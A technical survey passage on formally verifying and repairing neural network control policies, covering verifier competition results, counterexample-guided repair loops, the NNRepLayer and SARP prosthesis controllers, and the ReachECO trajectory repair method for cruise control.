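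Overall competition rankings are a poor guide for a control policy, because much of the benchmark set consists of image classifiers. Three benchmarks are closer to this problem. ACAS Xu has 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters. SafeNLP, a text classifier, has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. The Collins networks, which estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, have 400 to 800 inputs and up to 262,000 parameters. The prosthesis policy has 40 inputs, three layers of 32 ReLUs and about 3,500 parameters, so SafeNLP is the closest in size, though bounds are usually looser for three layers than for one.

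| Questions solved in 2026 | ACAS Xu (186) | SafeNLP (1,080) | Collins (62) | Penalties, all regular benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 1,080 | 62 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 1,080 | 62 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 1,047 | 62 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 963 | 62 | 94 |
| NNV | 177 | 899 | 62 | 0 |
| nnenum | 183 | 841 | 62 | 58 |

The time limits were 116 seconds per question for ACAS Xu and 20 seconds for SafeNLP. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu questions, some runs took days and a few never finished. Current tools can often settle a local question about networks of this size in seconds. On one of the slower ACAS Xu proofs, α,β-CROWN took 13 seconds, nnenum took 67, and NNV did not finish.

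Results outside the competition may be worse. The teams know the benchmarks in advance, and NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each one. Ladner and colleagues aim to reduce this tuning in future years. The developers of α,β-CROWN tell users to use the main version of the tool for ordinary work and the competition version only to reproduce the competition results.

For a repaired ReLU policy with a few dozen inputs, α,β-CROWN is the natural first choice. NNV or nnenum is more useful if the developer wants the whole set of violations, and a mixed-integer solver is more useful if they want to find the certified radius.

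### When a repair produces a network the tool cannot read

Changing the weights doesn't alter the network's structure, so any tool that could read the old policy can read the new one. Clamping the output adds only another ReLU layer, but patches can be harder to handle.

Kresse and colleagues took a ReLU controller for a car that follows another car, used the verifier NCubeV to find the regions where it was unsafe, and patched those regions with REASSURE. The repair took 88 seconds, added 2,350 parameters and changed the output at about 1.2% of states. But NCubeV doesn't support the patched network's architecture, so they reported the repair without a certificate for the closed loop. When they retrained the controller instead, the architecture stayed the same and NCubeV could certify the result. This took about 29 minutes on average and changed the output at 48% of states.

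Some verifiers accept only a single chain of layers, but REASSURE's patch runs beside the original network and joins it at the output. The two-level lattice networks in the competition also have parallel paths, and their proposer stacks the paths into one ordinary network with many zero weights. A REASSURE patch and the original network should stack the same way, with extra ReLUs carrying values forward along the shorter path. If a value v never falls below −c in the region, ReLU(v + c) equals v + c, and the next layer can subtract c. These extra ReLUs are stable and add little work. However, the steep ReLUs at the edge of the patch remain unstable for any neighbourhood that crosses that edge, so a verifier that accepts the stacked network may still fail to settle the question.

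PatchPro's indicator is a program outside the network, but the same patch is always on inside a single certified neighbourhood, so the developer can verify the sum of the original network and the patch there as an ordinary network. A decoupled network cannot be rewritten in ReLUs because its output can be discontinuous. A mixed-integer encoding can represent it by taking δ from the activation channel and applying it to the value channel. Few developers will want to write such an encoding by hand, so it is worth checking what the verifier supports before choosing a repair method.

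### How far to trust a proof

Competition penalties are the best public evidence on wrong verdicts, but they cover both false claims of proof and counterexamples that the organisers cannot confirm. Most of Agate's 955 penalties were probably for unconfirmed counterexamples, since its developer reports a last-minute bug that made them invalid. SafeNLP accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58. Some of these may also be for invalid counterexamples, because the organisers reject any counterexample that lies outside the input box, even by a rounding error.

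α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from the benchmark with planted counterexamples, where NeuralSAT received eight. α,β-CROWN solved the other 59 of its 60 questions, while NeuralSAT solved only 27.

The scoring can expose a false proof only if someone produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which placed tenth, reported proofs for all 200 questions about two vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This could be a real advance or a bug. The benchmark's proposers removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, although its developers compare its bounds with sampled runs to catch such errors.

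SobolBox is a clearer case. It samples the neighbourhood, uses local search to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports "unsat" if none of them violates the constraint. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Even so, the competition credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. One of those proofs was for a question that neither of the two leading tools could settle. NNV also offers a statistical mode for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. A developer who needs a certificate therefore has to know which method produced the verdict.

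#### Rounding

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs but make no such claim for GPUs. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and 64-bit is safer for a final certificate.

The deployed policy rounds too. In 32-bit arithmetic each operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a unit adds 32 terms whose absolute values sum to 100, the total error can reach roughly

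32 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100 ≈ 0.0002.

Errors from earlier layers add to this, so the figure is only a guide. A margin of 0.01 degrees on the ankle angle would be about fifty times larger and would barely reduce performance.

Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on all constraints, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed version of it. Ladner and colleagues therefore introduced the separate class for borderline counterexamples, which still earn points but no longer count as evidence against another tool's proof.

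#### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers can record a proof so that a separate program can check it. Within 0.3 of (2, 0), the record would be short. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at least 1.4, so both ReLUs are on and y = 2x₁ − 1.8. Doubling x₁ ≤ 2.3 gives y ≤ 2.8. In a larger problem, the record lists, for each case, non-negative multipliers that combine the known inequalities into a contradiction with y > 3. The checker repeats the additions in exact fractions and confirms that the cases cover the whole neighbourhood. Because the checker does no searching, it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to inspect.

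The Marabou and NeuralSAT teams have published methods of this type. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now most "unsat" verdicts come without one. The records also grow with the number of cases. A checked proof applies only to the network file and constraint that the developer supplied, in exact arithmetic, so checking it will not show whether the file differs from the deployed policy or whether somebody typed the wrong limit.

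### Acting on the verdict

After a "proved" verdict, the developer should store the network file, the region, the constraint, and the tool's version and settings, since the certificate applies only to that combination. The next repair will make the certificate out of date, although some tools can reuse parts of the old proof. A second verifier is most useful as a check if it shares little code with the first. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause wrong verdicts in both. PyRAT, run on an ordinary processor, or NNV in its exact mode would be a better check on α,β-CROWN.

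Developers should first test a counterexample on the deployed software. The competition's organisers ignore the output a tool reports and run the input through a reference program, and developers can do the same with the policy's own code. If the output exceeds the limit only by a rounding error, the policy needs a slightly larger margin. If the violation is clear but the input describes an impossible history, the region needs another constraint.

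If the violation is real, the developer can either add the input to the samples and repair again, or certify a smaller region, which need not be a square. In the example, the square with ε = 0.5 fails, but the rectangle with x₁ from 1.5 to 2.4 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5 is safe. This rectangle has 90% of the failed square's area, compared with 64% for the square with ε = 0.4.

An "unknown" verdict calls for more work, with the cheapest steps first:

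1. Search for a counterexample with random samples and gradient-based attacks. As SuperSimple's results suggest, this often settles the question if a violation exists.
2. Use tighter bounds, allow more splitting or raise the time limit. In the example, going from one strip to four was enough.
3. Try a tool with a different method. A question with few unstable ReLUs may suit a mixed-integer solver or exact sets.
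4. Divide the neighbourhood and keep the parts that the verifier can prove. Reducing ε from 0.3 to 0.2 would let even interval bounds succeed.
5. Repair again with a larger margin. With b = −2.2 instead of −1.8, interval bounds give exactly 3 at ε = 0.3, so the proof needs no splitting, but every output is 0.4 lower.

If the verdict is still "unknown", the undecided part stays outside the certificate and does not count towards coverage.

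## Repairing and verifying in a loop: the prosthesis controller and later work

When a verifier returns a real counterexample, the developer can add it to the repair samples and repair the policy again. Repeating this gives a loop:

1. Repair the policy so that it meets the constraint at every sample collected so far.
2. Run a verifier on the region to be certified, for example the neighbourhoods of the operating inputs.
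3. If the verifier proves the constraint, stop.
4. If it returns a counterexample, add that input to the samples and go back to step 1.

Boetius and colleagues call this loop counterexample-guided repair. The repair problem has one constraint for each of infinitely many inputs. The loop starts with a short list of these constraints and uses the verifier to find one missing from the list. The certificate depends only on the last verification, so step 1 can use any repair method, but the loop may never end.

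### Whether the loop ends

The earlier two-input policy y = R(x₁ + x₂) + R(x₁ − x₂) + b must satisfy y ≤ 3, and the repair changes only b. The developer wants to certify this limit for all inputs within 0.5 of (2, 0), where the output is 2x₁ + b. Repairing the sample (2, 0) gives b = −1. A verifier that looks for the worst violation then returns an input with x₁ = 2.5, where the output is 4. Repairing that input gives b = −2, which lowers the largest output in the neighbourhood to 3, so the loop ends.

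Many verifiers stop at the first violation they find, which may not be the worst. Suppose the verifier always returns an input halfway between the edge of the safe part and the edge of the neighbourhood. It returns x₁ = 2.25, then 2.375, then 2.4375, and b falls from −1 to −1.5, −1.75 and −1.875. The excess over the limit halves each time but never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic the loop runs forever.

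Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop can fail to end when the verifier may return any counterexample. When the verifier always returns the worst one, they prove that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. For whole ReLU networks, they show that the loop can still run forever if the input set is unbounded. They leave the question open for bounded sets, which include neighbourhoods and the input sets of the ACAS Xu properties.

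In practice, the choice of counterexample seems to matter little. In experiments on ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier, repair was always faster with verifiers that stopped at the first violation. Searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer. Falsifiers, which find violations quickly but cannot prove that there are none, often saved even more time. A developer can use a falsifier in the early rounds and switch to the verifier when the falsifier finds nothing.

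Two restrictions on the repair force the loop to end. The first is to change only the output layer, which leaves the corners of the policy's linear regions where they are. The worst violation of a linear limit is always at one of these corners. If the verifier returns that corner, each round finds a new one, because the repair already enforces the limit at the earlier ones. There are finitely many corners, so the loop ends with either a proof or a repair step that has no solution.

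The second is a margin. Suppose every repair keeps the outputs at all earlier samples at least m below the limit, and L bounds how fast the output of any repaired policy can change. Then no new counterexample can lie within m/L of an earlier sample, and a bounded region can hold only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end. In the example, a margin of 0.1 ends the loop after at most nine further repairs, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. But with 40 inputs, ε = 1 and m/L = 0.5, the same argument allows about 10²⁴ rounds, so it does not guarantee that the loop ends in a practical amount of time.

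### From single counterexamples to whole unsafe regions

Boetius and colleagues trace the loop to a similar one in Goldberger and colleagues' *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020). Goldberger and colleagues also used a verifier in the repair step, to compute the smallest weight change that corrects a counterexample. They changed only the output layer, and their guarantee covered one counterexample at a time.

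Dong and colleagues' *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2021) starts from a region instead of a point. As Majd and colleagues describe the method, it divides the neighbourhood of a counterexample until it finds a part in which every input violates the constraint, then identifies and repairs the neurons responsible. It works on ordinary feed-forward networks, but the repair step does not account for how the change affects the network's overall performance. SpecRepair (Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, 2022) uses a falsifier to find counterexamples and accounts for overall performance by retraining the network with them as constraints.

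All of these repairs work from a few violations at a time. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues instead compute every violation in the region before each repair. They use exact sets, as NNV and nnenum do, and trace each unsafe set of outputs back to the inputs that produce it. This gives a list of unsafe polytopes, each inside one linear region of the network. The repair's training step uses the corners of these polytopes. In the example with b = −1, the unsafe part of the neighbourhood is the strip with x₁ between 2 and 2.5, so the training step would receive its four corners.

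For each corner, the method finds the nearest permitted output and moves it slightly further into the safe region. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) added these corrected pairs to the training data and retrained. The published version includes the distances to the safe outputs in the training loss, optionally with a second term for the error on the original data. Without the second term, the method needs no training data, which is useful when a network's developer has not released any.

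#### Collision avoidance

The earlier version has results for HorizontalCAS, a collision avoidance system from the ACAS Xu family. Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and wrote three safety properties for them. Eleven networks violated at least one property, and the loop repaired all eleven. Nine needed two or three rounds and less than a minute. The other two needed 11 and 14 rounds, and the slower one took 18 minutes. Accuracy rose in ten of the eleven networks, by up to 2.25 percentage points, and fell by 0.31 points in the other.

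Repairing one property never broke another. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the properties apply to parts of the input space that are far apart. Properties that apply to neighbouring inputs, such as the limits on a prosthetic ankle from one moment to the next, may be harder to repair independently.

The published version turns to the original ACAS Xu networks, which have six layers of 50 ReLUs. Yang and colleagues find that 35 of the 45 networks violate at least one of their properties. Other researchers count 36, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding, so rounding decided whether one network needed repair. The original training data is not public, so they drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs at random from the input space. They report that the repaired networks are provably safe and lose negligible performance, but the random test set measures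 performance on inputs that aircraft may rarely meet.

#### The rocket lander

Their second test is a policy that lands a simulated rocket on a moving barge. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), so there is no list of correct actions to retrain on. Its nine inputs are the rocket's position, speed, tilt and rate of turn, plus the three previous commands. Its outputs set the power and angle of the main engine and the side thrusters. One safety property applies when the rocket is tilted by 6 to 20 degrees and still turning in the direction of the tilt. It requires the main engine, the side thrusters or both to counteract the tilt.

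The loop computes the unsafe states exactly, then starts a practice landing from each corner of the unsafe regions. Whenever the policy takes an unsafe action, it receives a penalty equal to the lowest reward in its earlier training. Training and analysis alternate until no unsafe states remain. Yang and colleagues report that this succeeded with little loss of performance.

Exact sets need a bounded region, but some of the rocket's inputs, such as its speed, have no natural limit. Yang and colleagues therefore used the range of states that the original policy visited during training. The proof covers every input in that range, far more than a set of neighbourhoods would, but it no longer applies if a gust pushes the rocket outside the range.

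These results depend on the networks having few inputs, because the number of exact sets can double with every unstable ReLU. To reduce the number of sets, Yang and colleagues first run a rough check on each one and discard those that are clearly safe. They report a fivefold speedup, but on the eleven HorizontalCAS networks the method took about the same time with and without the check. For a policy with 40 inputs, verifying neighbourhoods is more realistic than verifying the whole input space.

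### The prosthesis controller

Majd and colleagues' repair method for the prosthetic ankle, NNRepLayer, changes the weights of one layer. The developer chooses the layer and a list of samples xₙ with recorded target outputs tₙ, and a solver looks for the new weights that

minimise Σ (yₙ − tₙ)² + δ

subject to three sets of conditions:

- yₙ is the output of the repaired policy at xₙ.
- Ψ(xₙ, yₙ) holds at every sample that the developer wants to repair.
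- No weight or bias in the chosen layer changes by more than δ.

The first term keeps the policy close to its training data and the second keeps the change of weights small.

Changing a single layer keeps the problem manageable. The earlier layers stay the same, so their outputs at each sample are known, and the changed layer's output is linear in the unknown weights. The later layers multiply that output by fixed weights. If two layers changed at once, the problem would include products of unknown weights.

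The ReLUs remain difficult because they need the same on-off variables as in mixed-integer verification, with a separate set for each sample. Repairing the last hidden layer of the prosthesis policy on 150 samples requires up to 150 × 32 = 4,800 of these variables, and each counterexample from the loop adds up to 32 more. Repairing the output layer requires none, because no ReLU comes after it. But for two of the three constraints, the limit on the rate of change and the if-then rule, Majd and colleagues found that the repair problem had no solution when only the output layer could change.

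#### The conditional theorem

Majd and colleagues run NNRepLayer in a loop with a sound verifier to extend the guarantee beyond the repair samples. They prove that if the loop ends, the repaired policy satisfies Ψ throughout the "target input space", but they do not prove that the loop ends.

The loop ends when the verifier returns no violations, so none remain. This holds only if the verifier returns an empty list exactly when it has proved that there are no violations. A verifier that stops with "unknown" also returns no violations, so a program that treats the two cases alike would end the loop without a certificate. The developer therefore has to make the loop stop only on "proved".

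The printed algorithm also departs from the loop Boetius and colleagues define by replacing the old samples with the verifier's new counterexamples instead of adding to them. The theorem still holds as long as the verifier checks the whole target each time, but the change can keep the loop from ending. This happens with the one-input policy from the first section, y = R(x) − ½R(−x) + b, when its output must stay between −1 and 1 and the repair may change only b. The sample x = 2 requires b to be at most −1, and x = −2 requires it to be at least 0. A loop that discards old samples will lower b for the first, raise it for the second, and repeat without end. A loop that keeps both samples finds in the second round that no value of b works, so the developer knows to change a weight instead.

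#### The experiment

Majd and colleagues trained the policy to predict a healthy volunteer's ankle angle from the thigh and shin readings. For the rate limit, they trained a version that also receives the ten previous commands, giving it 50 inputs instead of 40. They repaired each policy on 150 samples, only some of which violated the constraint, and tested it on 2,000 others. In simulation, they tightened the upper limit on the ankle angle from 24 to 10 degrees to make the repair harder.

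They compared NNRepLayer with fine-tuning, which continues to train the old policy on the failures; retraining, which starts from scratch; and REASSURE. For fine-tuning and retraining, somebody had to label the failures by hand with outputs that meet the constraint. Each cell below gives the share of failing test inputs that the repair corrected, the share of test inputs that it newly broke, and the time it took, averaged over 50 runs.

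| Method | Output range | Rate limit | If-then rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 99%; 0.09%; 233 s | 98%; 0.19%; 112 s | 93%; 0.11%; 480 s |
| Retraining | 98%; 0.65%; 127 s | 98%; 0.28%; 101 s | 76%; 0.12%; 180 s |
| Fine-tuning | 97%; 0.95%; 25 s | 88%; 2.47%; 8 s | 72%; 0.27%; 18 s |
| REASSURE | 97%; 0%; 14 s | 19%; 85%; 30 s | No solution |

NNRepLayer's clearest advantage is on the if-then rule, where it corrected 17 percentage points more failures than retraining. On the rate limit, the two methods perform almost equally. The difference in newly broken inputs, 0.19% against 0.28%, is smaller than the variation between runs. NNRepLayer also does not always stay closest to the original policy. On the output range, its commands differed from the original ones by 1.4 on average, compared with 1.2 after fine-tuning.

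Fine-tuning and retraining can also provide the solver's guarantee at the samples. Majd and colleagues continued both until every failure in the repair set met the constraint. Because the set is finite, running the network on it is enough to prove this. The solver's benefits are that it needs no hand-made labels and can report when no solution exists.

REASSURE broke 85% of the test inputs on the rate limit, which is puzzling because Fu and Li's proofs allow newly broken inputs only in the thin strip around each patched region. Wide strips could explain this, since their width depends on a setting the developer chooses. Majd and colleagues contacted REASSURE's creators to check their own setup. They also found that REASSURE's patches produced very large commands in the repaired regions, even for the output range, where the share of corrected failures looks good.

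The volunteer then walked for ten minutes on the prosthesis, using an adapter that lets an able-bodied person wear it. Majd and colleagues report that the commands stayed between −14 and 24 degrees with the policy repaired for the output range, and within the rate limit with the other policy. They did not test the if-then rule this way, although that constraint had the most failures left after repair.

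### What the verifier checked

The only verified result from the loop concerns the output range. Majd and colleagues used MIPVerify to check the neighbourhoods of inputs at which the policy had violated the constraint.

| Repair rounds | ε | Neighbourhoods in which the constraint holds throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 100% |

This is the evidence behind the phrase "locally safe". Going from 88% to 100% in one more round is encouraging, because the theory allows for many more rounds. The inputs were also a demanding test, since the original policy had failed at every one of them. But Majd and colleagues do not report how many neighbourhoods they checked, so it is hard to tell how much the third round changed.

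They report no such verification for the rate limit or the if-then rule. Verification matters most for the if-then rule, because a clamp cannot enforce it without making the command jump. It matters least for the output range, which a clamp can guarantee for every input.

Majd and colleagues also give no unit for ε, and the strength of the result depends on it. If the inputs are in their original units, ε = 1 allows each angle to vary by 1 degree and each angular velocity by 1 degree per second. The certificate would then not cover the sensors' own errors, since the thigh sensor in the earlier example needed 3 degrees and 6 degrees per second. If the inputs had been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a neighbourhood with ε = 1 would contain the entire domain and the guarantee would be global, which they would surely have mentioned. If the inputs had been rescaled by their standard deviation, the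 guarantee would fall somewhere between these two cases.

There is also a gap between the theorem and the experiment. The theorem covers a target input space, which Majd and colleagues write as 𝒳ᵣ, the set of inputs on which the policy has to meet the constraint. This could be every combination of sensor readings that a walking person can produce. The experiment covers neighbourhoods around a list of failures. The theorem applies to it only if the target is defined as the union of those neighbourhoods, and then it guarantees nothing about the inputs between them. This is easy to miss because the algorithm uses 𝒳ᵣ for both the target and the verifier's list of counterexamples.

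Centring the neighbourhoods on inputs recorded during the walking test and including the if-then rule would make the result more useful. The policy is small enough for current verifiers.

### How long each round takes

The repair step is likely to be slower than the verification. The largest policy that Majd and colleagues repaired had 256 ReLUs in each hidden layer, a common size in robotics. With 1,000 samples, repairing its last hidden layer would take up to 256,000 on-off variables. They stopped the solver after ten hours and used the best solution it had found, which corrected every failing test input. A solution with a smaller error may exist, but stopping early does not weaken the guarantee at the samples, because any solution has to satisfy the constraint there. At ten hours per repair, a loop of three rounds would take more than a day.

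Repairing only part of a layer might shorten this. In a network with 64 ReLUs per layer, Majd and colleagues let the solver change only ten units and ran it for 30 minutes, whereas the full repair took six hours. The best choice of units came close to the full repair, with a final objective of 43.0 against 40.3, but some choices had no solution. They found the good choices by first running a full repair with an extra penalty on the number and size of the changes, so partial repair saves time only if someone finds a faster way to pick the units.

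#### Reusing the previous proof

An incremental verifier, such as Ugare and colleagues' IVAN, saves time in each round by reusing the way the previous proof divided the problem into cases. For the policy with halved weights, y = ½R(x₁ + x₂) + ½R(x₁ − x₂), the proof that y ≤ 3 on the whole domain required five bounds, two that were too loose and three for the final cases.

Suppose the next repair lowers both weights to 0.45. The old bounds no longer apply, but the old division into three cases still works, so the verifier can start there and compute three bounds instead of five. In general, a proof with k cases involves k − 1 failed attempts, so skipping them saves at most about half the work. IVAN's average speedups are larger because it also removes splits that contributed little to the first proof.

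If a repair changes only one layer, the verifier can also reuse everything it has computed about the earlier layers for the same neighbourhood. For example, after a repair of the prosthesis policy's last hidden layer, the bounds on the first two layers still hold. Computing those bounds is often a large part of the work.

Incremental verification would still reduce NNRepLayer's total time only modestly. IVAN made verification 3.8 times faster on average for collision avoidance networks. If a round consists of 480 seconds of repair and 60 seconds of verification, the same speedup would save 44 seconds, or 8%. Incremental verification is more useful when the repair is quick, as with fine-tuning, or when the developer must recheck thousands of neighbourhoods after each change.

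### Repair by gradient descent

SARP, a 2024 method by Majd and colleagues, replaces the mixed-integer program with ordinary gradient training. This lets them change all layers at once, use activation functions other than ReLUs, and constrain both a command and its predicted effects. Each violation adds a penalty to the training loss, and the penalties grow each round until every training sample satisfies the constraints.

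If training ends, the samples meet the constraint, because the last step tests them. But there is no longer a solver that guarantees a solution at the samples or reports that none exists, and training may go on indefinitely.

The method now handles larger networks and another kind of constraint. For a new prosthesis policy with two layers of 512 ReLUs, Majd and colleagues limited the heel pressure predicted by a second network to 50 newtons per square centimetre. In offline tests, the repairs corrected at least 99% of the unsafe samples. On inputs that were safe before the repair, the error in the commands rose by 2% when the policy received pressure sensor readings and by 30% when it did not. They tested the policies on one person.

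SARP has no verifier in its loop. Majd and colleagues suggest adding Yang and colleagues' reachability tool but report no results from it. The problem would be much larger than those the tool has solved. The verifier would have to treat the policy and the predictive model as one network, with about 1,500 ReLUs and 80 inputs when the pressure sensors are included, compared with 300 ReLUs and five inputs in HorizontalCAS. It would be more practical to start by verifying neighbourhoods of recorded inputs. Even then, the proof would cover only the predicted pressure, and the real pressure could be higher wherever the prediction is wrong.

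By contrast, Kresse and colleagues verified their retrained car controller in 2026, and their certificate covers the car's movement as well as the controller's output.

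## From safe outputs to safe trajectories

A local certificate covers a single decision. Whether it also covers the next one depends on where the first takes the system. The two-input policy with b = −1.8 meets its limit, y ≤ 3, everywhere within 0.4 of (2, 0). Suppose that x₁ and x₂ describe the state of a machine, that x₂ halves at every step, and that the output pushes x₁ upwards:

x₁ → x₁ + 0.1y

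At (2.4, 0), on the edge of the certified neighbourhood, the output is exactly 3, which is within the limit. The machine then moves to (2.7, 0), where the output is 3.6. If the machine starts from the centre, the violation comes one step later. x₁ goes from 2 to 2.22 and then to 2.484, where the output is 3.17.

Now suppose that the output acts as a correction instead:

x₁ → x₁ − 0.25(y − 2.2)

Inside the neighbourhood, y = 2x₁ − 1.8, so the new value of x₁ is ½x₁ + 1. Values of x₁ between 1.6 and 2.4 lead to values between 1.8 and 2.2, and x₂, which started within 0.4 of zero, is now within 0.2 of it. Every state in the neighbourhood therefore leads to a state in the neighbourhood, so it is an invariant set. The constraint holds for ever, although the verifier checked only one decision.

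The policy and its certificate are the same in both cases. Only the dynamics (the rule that gives the next state) differ, so a verifier that checks only the network cannot detect the difference.

### Following boxes of states around the loop

Few machines have dynamics this simple. Closed-loop reachability analysis handles harder cases by following sets of states instead of single ones. A program starts with a box around all the initial states, encloses every output the policy can give there, then encloses every state that can follow, and repeats this at each step. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one.

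The enclosures can lose the link between a state and its output. In the second example, x₁ starts between 1.6 and 2.4, and y lies between 1.4 and 3. Treating these ranges as independent gives a next x₁ between 1.4 and 2.6, so the set seems to grow when it actually shrinks. Splitting the starting interval at 2 solves this. The lower half leads to values between 1.6 and 2.2 and the upper half to values between 1.8 and 2.4, all inside the original interval.

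A policy that gives the same output throughout each cell of a grid avoids the difficulty. Suppose the policy rounds x₁ to the middle of a cell 0.2 wide before it computes the output. Each cell then shifts by a fixed amount:

| Cell (values of x₁) | Output | Next values of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.75 to 1.95 |
| 1.8 to 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.85 to 2.05 |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.95 to 2.15 |
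| 2.2 to 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.05 to 2.25 |

The program splits the interval from 1.75 to 1.95 at the cell border, 1.8, because the policy will act differently on the two parts. The cell from 1.8 to 2.0 now contains parts of three intervals, and the program merges those parts into one interval. Without merging, the intervals could multiply at every step.

All the new values lie between 1.75 and 2.25, inside the range the program started from. This is a fixed point, which means that repeating the step can never lead outside the starting range. The program can therefore stop after one step with a guarantee that holds for every later step.

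Merging boxes can cause false alarms. With two or more state variables, the smallest box around several others usually also contains states that were in none of them. If any of those states is unsafe, it will look reachable.

### When it is too late to act

A failed analysis shows where trajectories may become unsafe, but the decision that needs changing may come several steps earlier. Kresse and colleagues use a cruise control benchmark in which a car follows another that travels at constant speed. The car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate or brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At a closing speed of v metres per second, it needs a gap of more than v²/200 metres to avoid a collision. At 20 metres per second, that is 2 metres.

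Suppose the gap is only 1.9 metres. One step of full braking halves the closing speed to 10 metres per second and leaves a gap of 0.4 metres. But the car now needs more than 0.5 metres to stop, so it hits the other car during the next step. A repair that checked only one step ahead would have accepted the first state as safe.

Kresse and colleagues call the set of such states the losing set. From any state in it, no sequence of available actions avoids the unsafe states forever. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set, in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system inside. Some policy could therefore keep the system inside, but the set is invariant for a particular policy only if that policy does so.

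If the losing set is known, trajectory repair becomes a one-step problem, because the developer only has to choose actions that keep the system out of that set. For the cruise control benchmark, the braking formula gives the set exactly. But for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can compute it.

### How ReachECO repairs a policy

ReachECO, the repair procedure of Kresse and colleagues, can start with only the unsafe states and find parts of the losing set as it runs. It repairs policies that give one action per grid cell. Kresse and colleagues use one such type, Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which compare each input with a list of thresholds and pass the results through small lookup tables. Developers can train them by gradient descent, like ordinary networks, and then run them as digital circuits.

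The procedure alternates between a forward analysis and a backward search:

1. Propagate the starting boxes one decision at a time. A step passes if the system touches no unsafe state before the next decision and the resulting boxes touch no state already known to be losing.
2. For each box that fails, look for a different action that passes.
3. If no action does, go back to the box one step earlier and look for an action that allows two safe steps, then three from the box before that, and so on.
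4. Choose one action for every grid cell so that all the failures found so far have a safe continuation.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect. Stop at a fixed point or at a set number of steps.

The search in step 3 resembles a game. Because an action can lead to several boxes, ReachECO has to find one that leaves a safe action in every resulting box, and so on to the required depth. If every available action from a box leads entirely into known losing states, ReachECO records that box as losing too, so that later searches can skip it.

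Step 4 is difficult because the searches run separately. A car may have to steer left around a pillar from one part of a cell and right from another, but the cell can have only one action. ReachECO therefore keeps all the safe continuations it finds, and a constraint solver searches for a combination without conflicts, preferably close to the original policy. If there is none, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting failures back one step, where the boxes may lie in different cells. It returns "unknown" only if it cannot find a safe continuation from the starting states or if the requirements there conflict.

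ReachECO also checks for false alarms caused by merging. When a merged box fails, ReachECO recomputes the last step for the boxes that went into it, without merging them. If the failure disappears, ReachECO leaves the policy unchanged and stops merging in that cell at that time step.

#### A local patch can have distant effects

The finished repair is a list of cells, each with a correction. When an input lies in one of these cells, an extra circuit adds that cell's correction to the output. Everywhere else, it adds exactly zero. REASSURE's corrections fade out across a thin strip, but this patch doesn't need one because a grid policy's output already jumps from cell to cell. Even before repair, those jumps make this type of policy a poor fit for a machine that cannot tolerate them.

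The patch leaves the output unchanged at all other inputs, but a different action in one cell changes the next state and, through it, every later state on that trajectory. A proof about trajectories therefore remains valid only for starting states from which the system never enters a patched cell, so ReachECO repeats the forward analysis after each repair.

#### What the guarantees assume

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, meaning that if it returns a policy, no trajectory from the starting set becomes unsafe within the certified number of steps. If the analysis reached a fixed point, the guarantee holds for any number of steps. The proof assumes that the enclosures contain everything the real system can do, so a certificate for the cruise control benchmark would not apply to a car whose brakes are weaker than those in the model.

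They also prove that the repair process always finishes. The policy has finitely many cells and the repair can choose from finitely many actions, so there are finitely many possible policies, and each repair adds a requirement that rules out the policy that just failed. The proof also assumes a limited number of time steps and a solver that always finds a valid combination when one exists. This is a stronger result than the general repair loop has for ReLU networks, but it doesn't guarantee a practical running time, because the number of possible policies can be enormous. In one of their experiments, with 40,000 cells and up to nine choices for each, it exceeds 10³⁸⁰⁰⁰.

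Completeness is the weakest of the three guarantees. If some policy on the same grid would pass the unmerged analysis, ReachECO will find a certified repair, provided that its search tries every action. Kresse and colleagues call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". Trying that one policy's actions wherever they matter would be enough, but the developer does not know these actions in advance. The guarantee also does not cover a policy that is safe but fails the analysis because the enclosures are too loose. An "unknown" from ReachECO therefore does not prove that no safe policy exists.

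### Three tests

#### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for the cruise control benchmark. For each controller, between 12% and 33% of 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision. The starting boxes for the repair covered about 96% of the states in which the car was closing on the one ahead, the gap was below a chosen maximum, and a collision was still avoidable.

With a maximum gap of 30 metres, the running time depended heavily on what ReachECO knew about the losing set:

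| Knowledge of the losing set | Average time for repair and verification |
|---|---|
| None, and none recorded during the search | 163 s |
| None at first, but recorded during the search | 29 s |
| A part computed in advance | 11 s |
| The exact set | 3 s |

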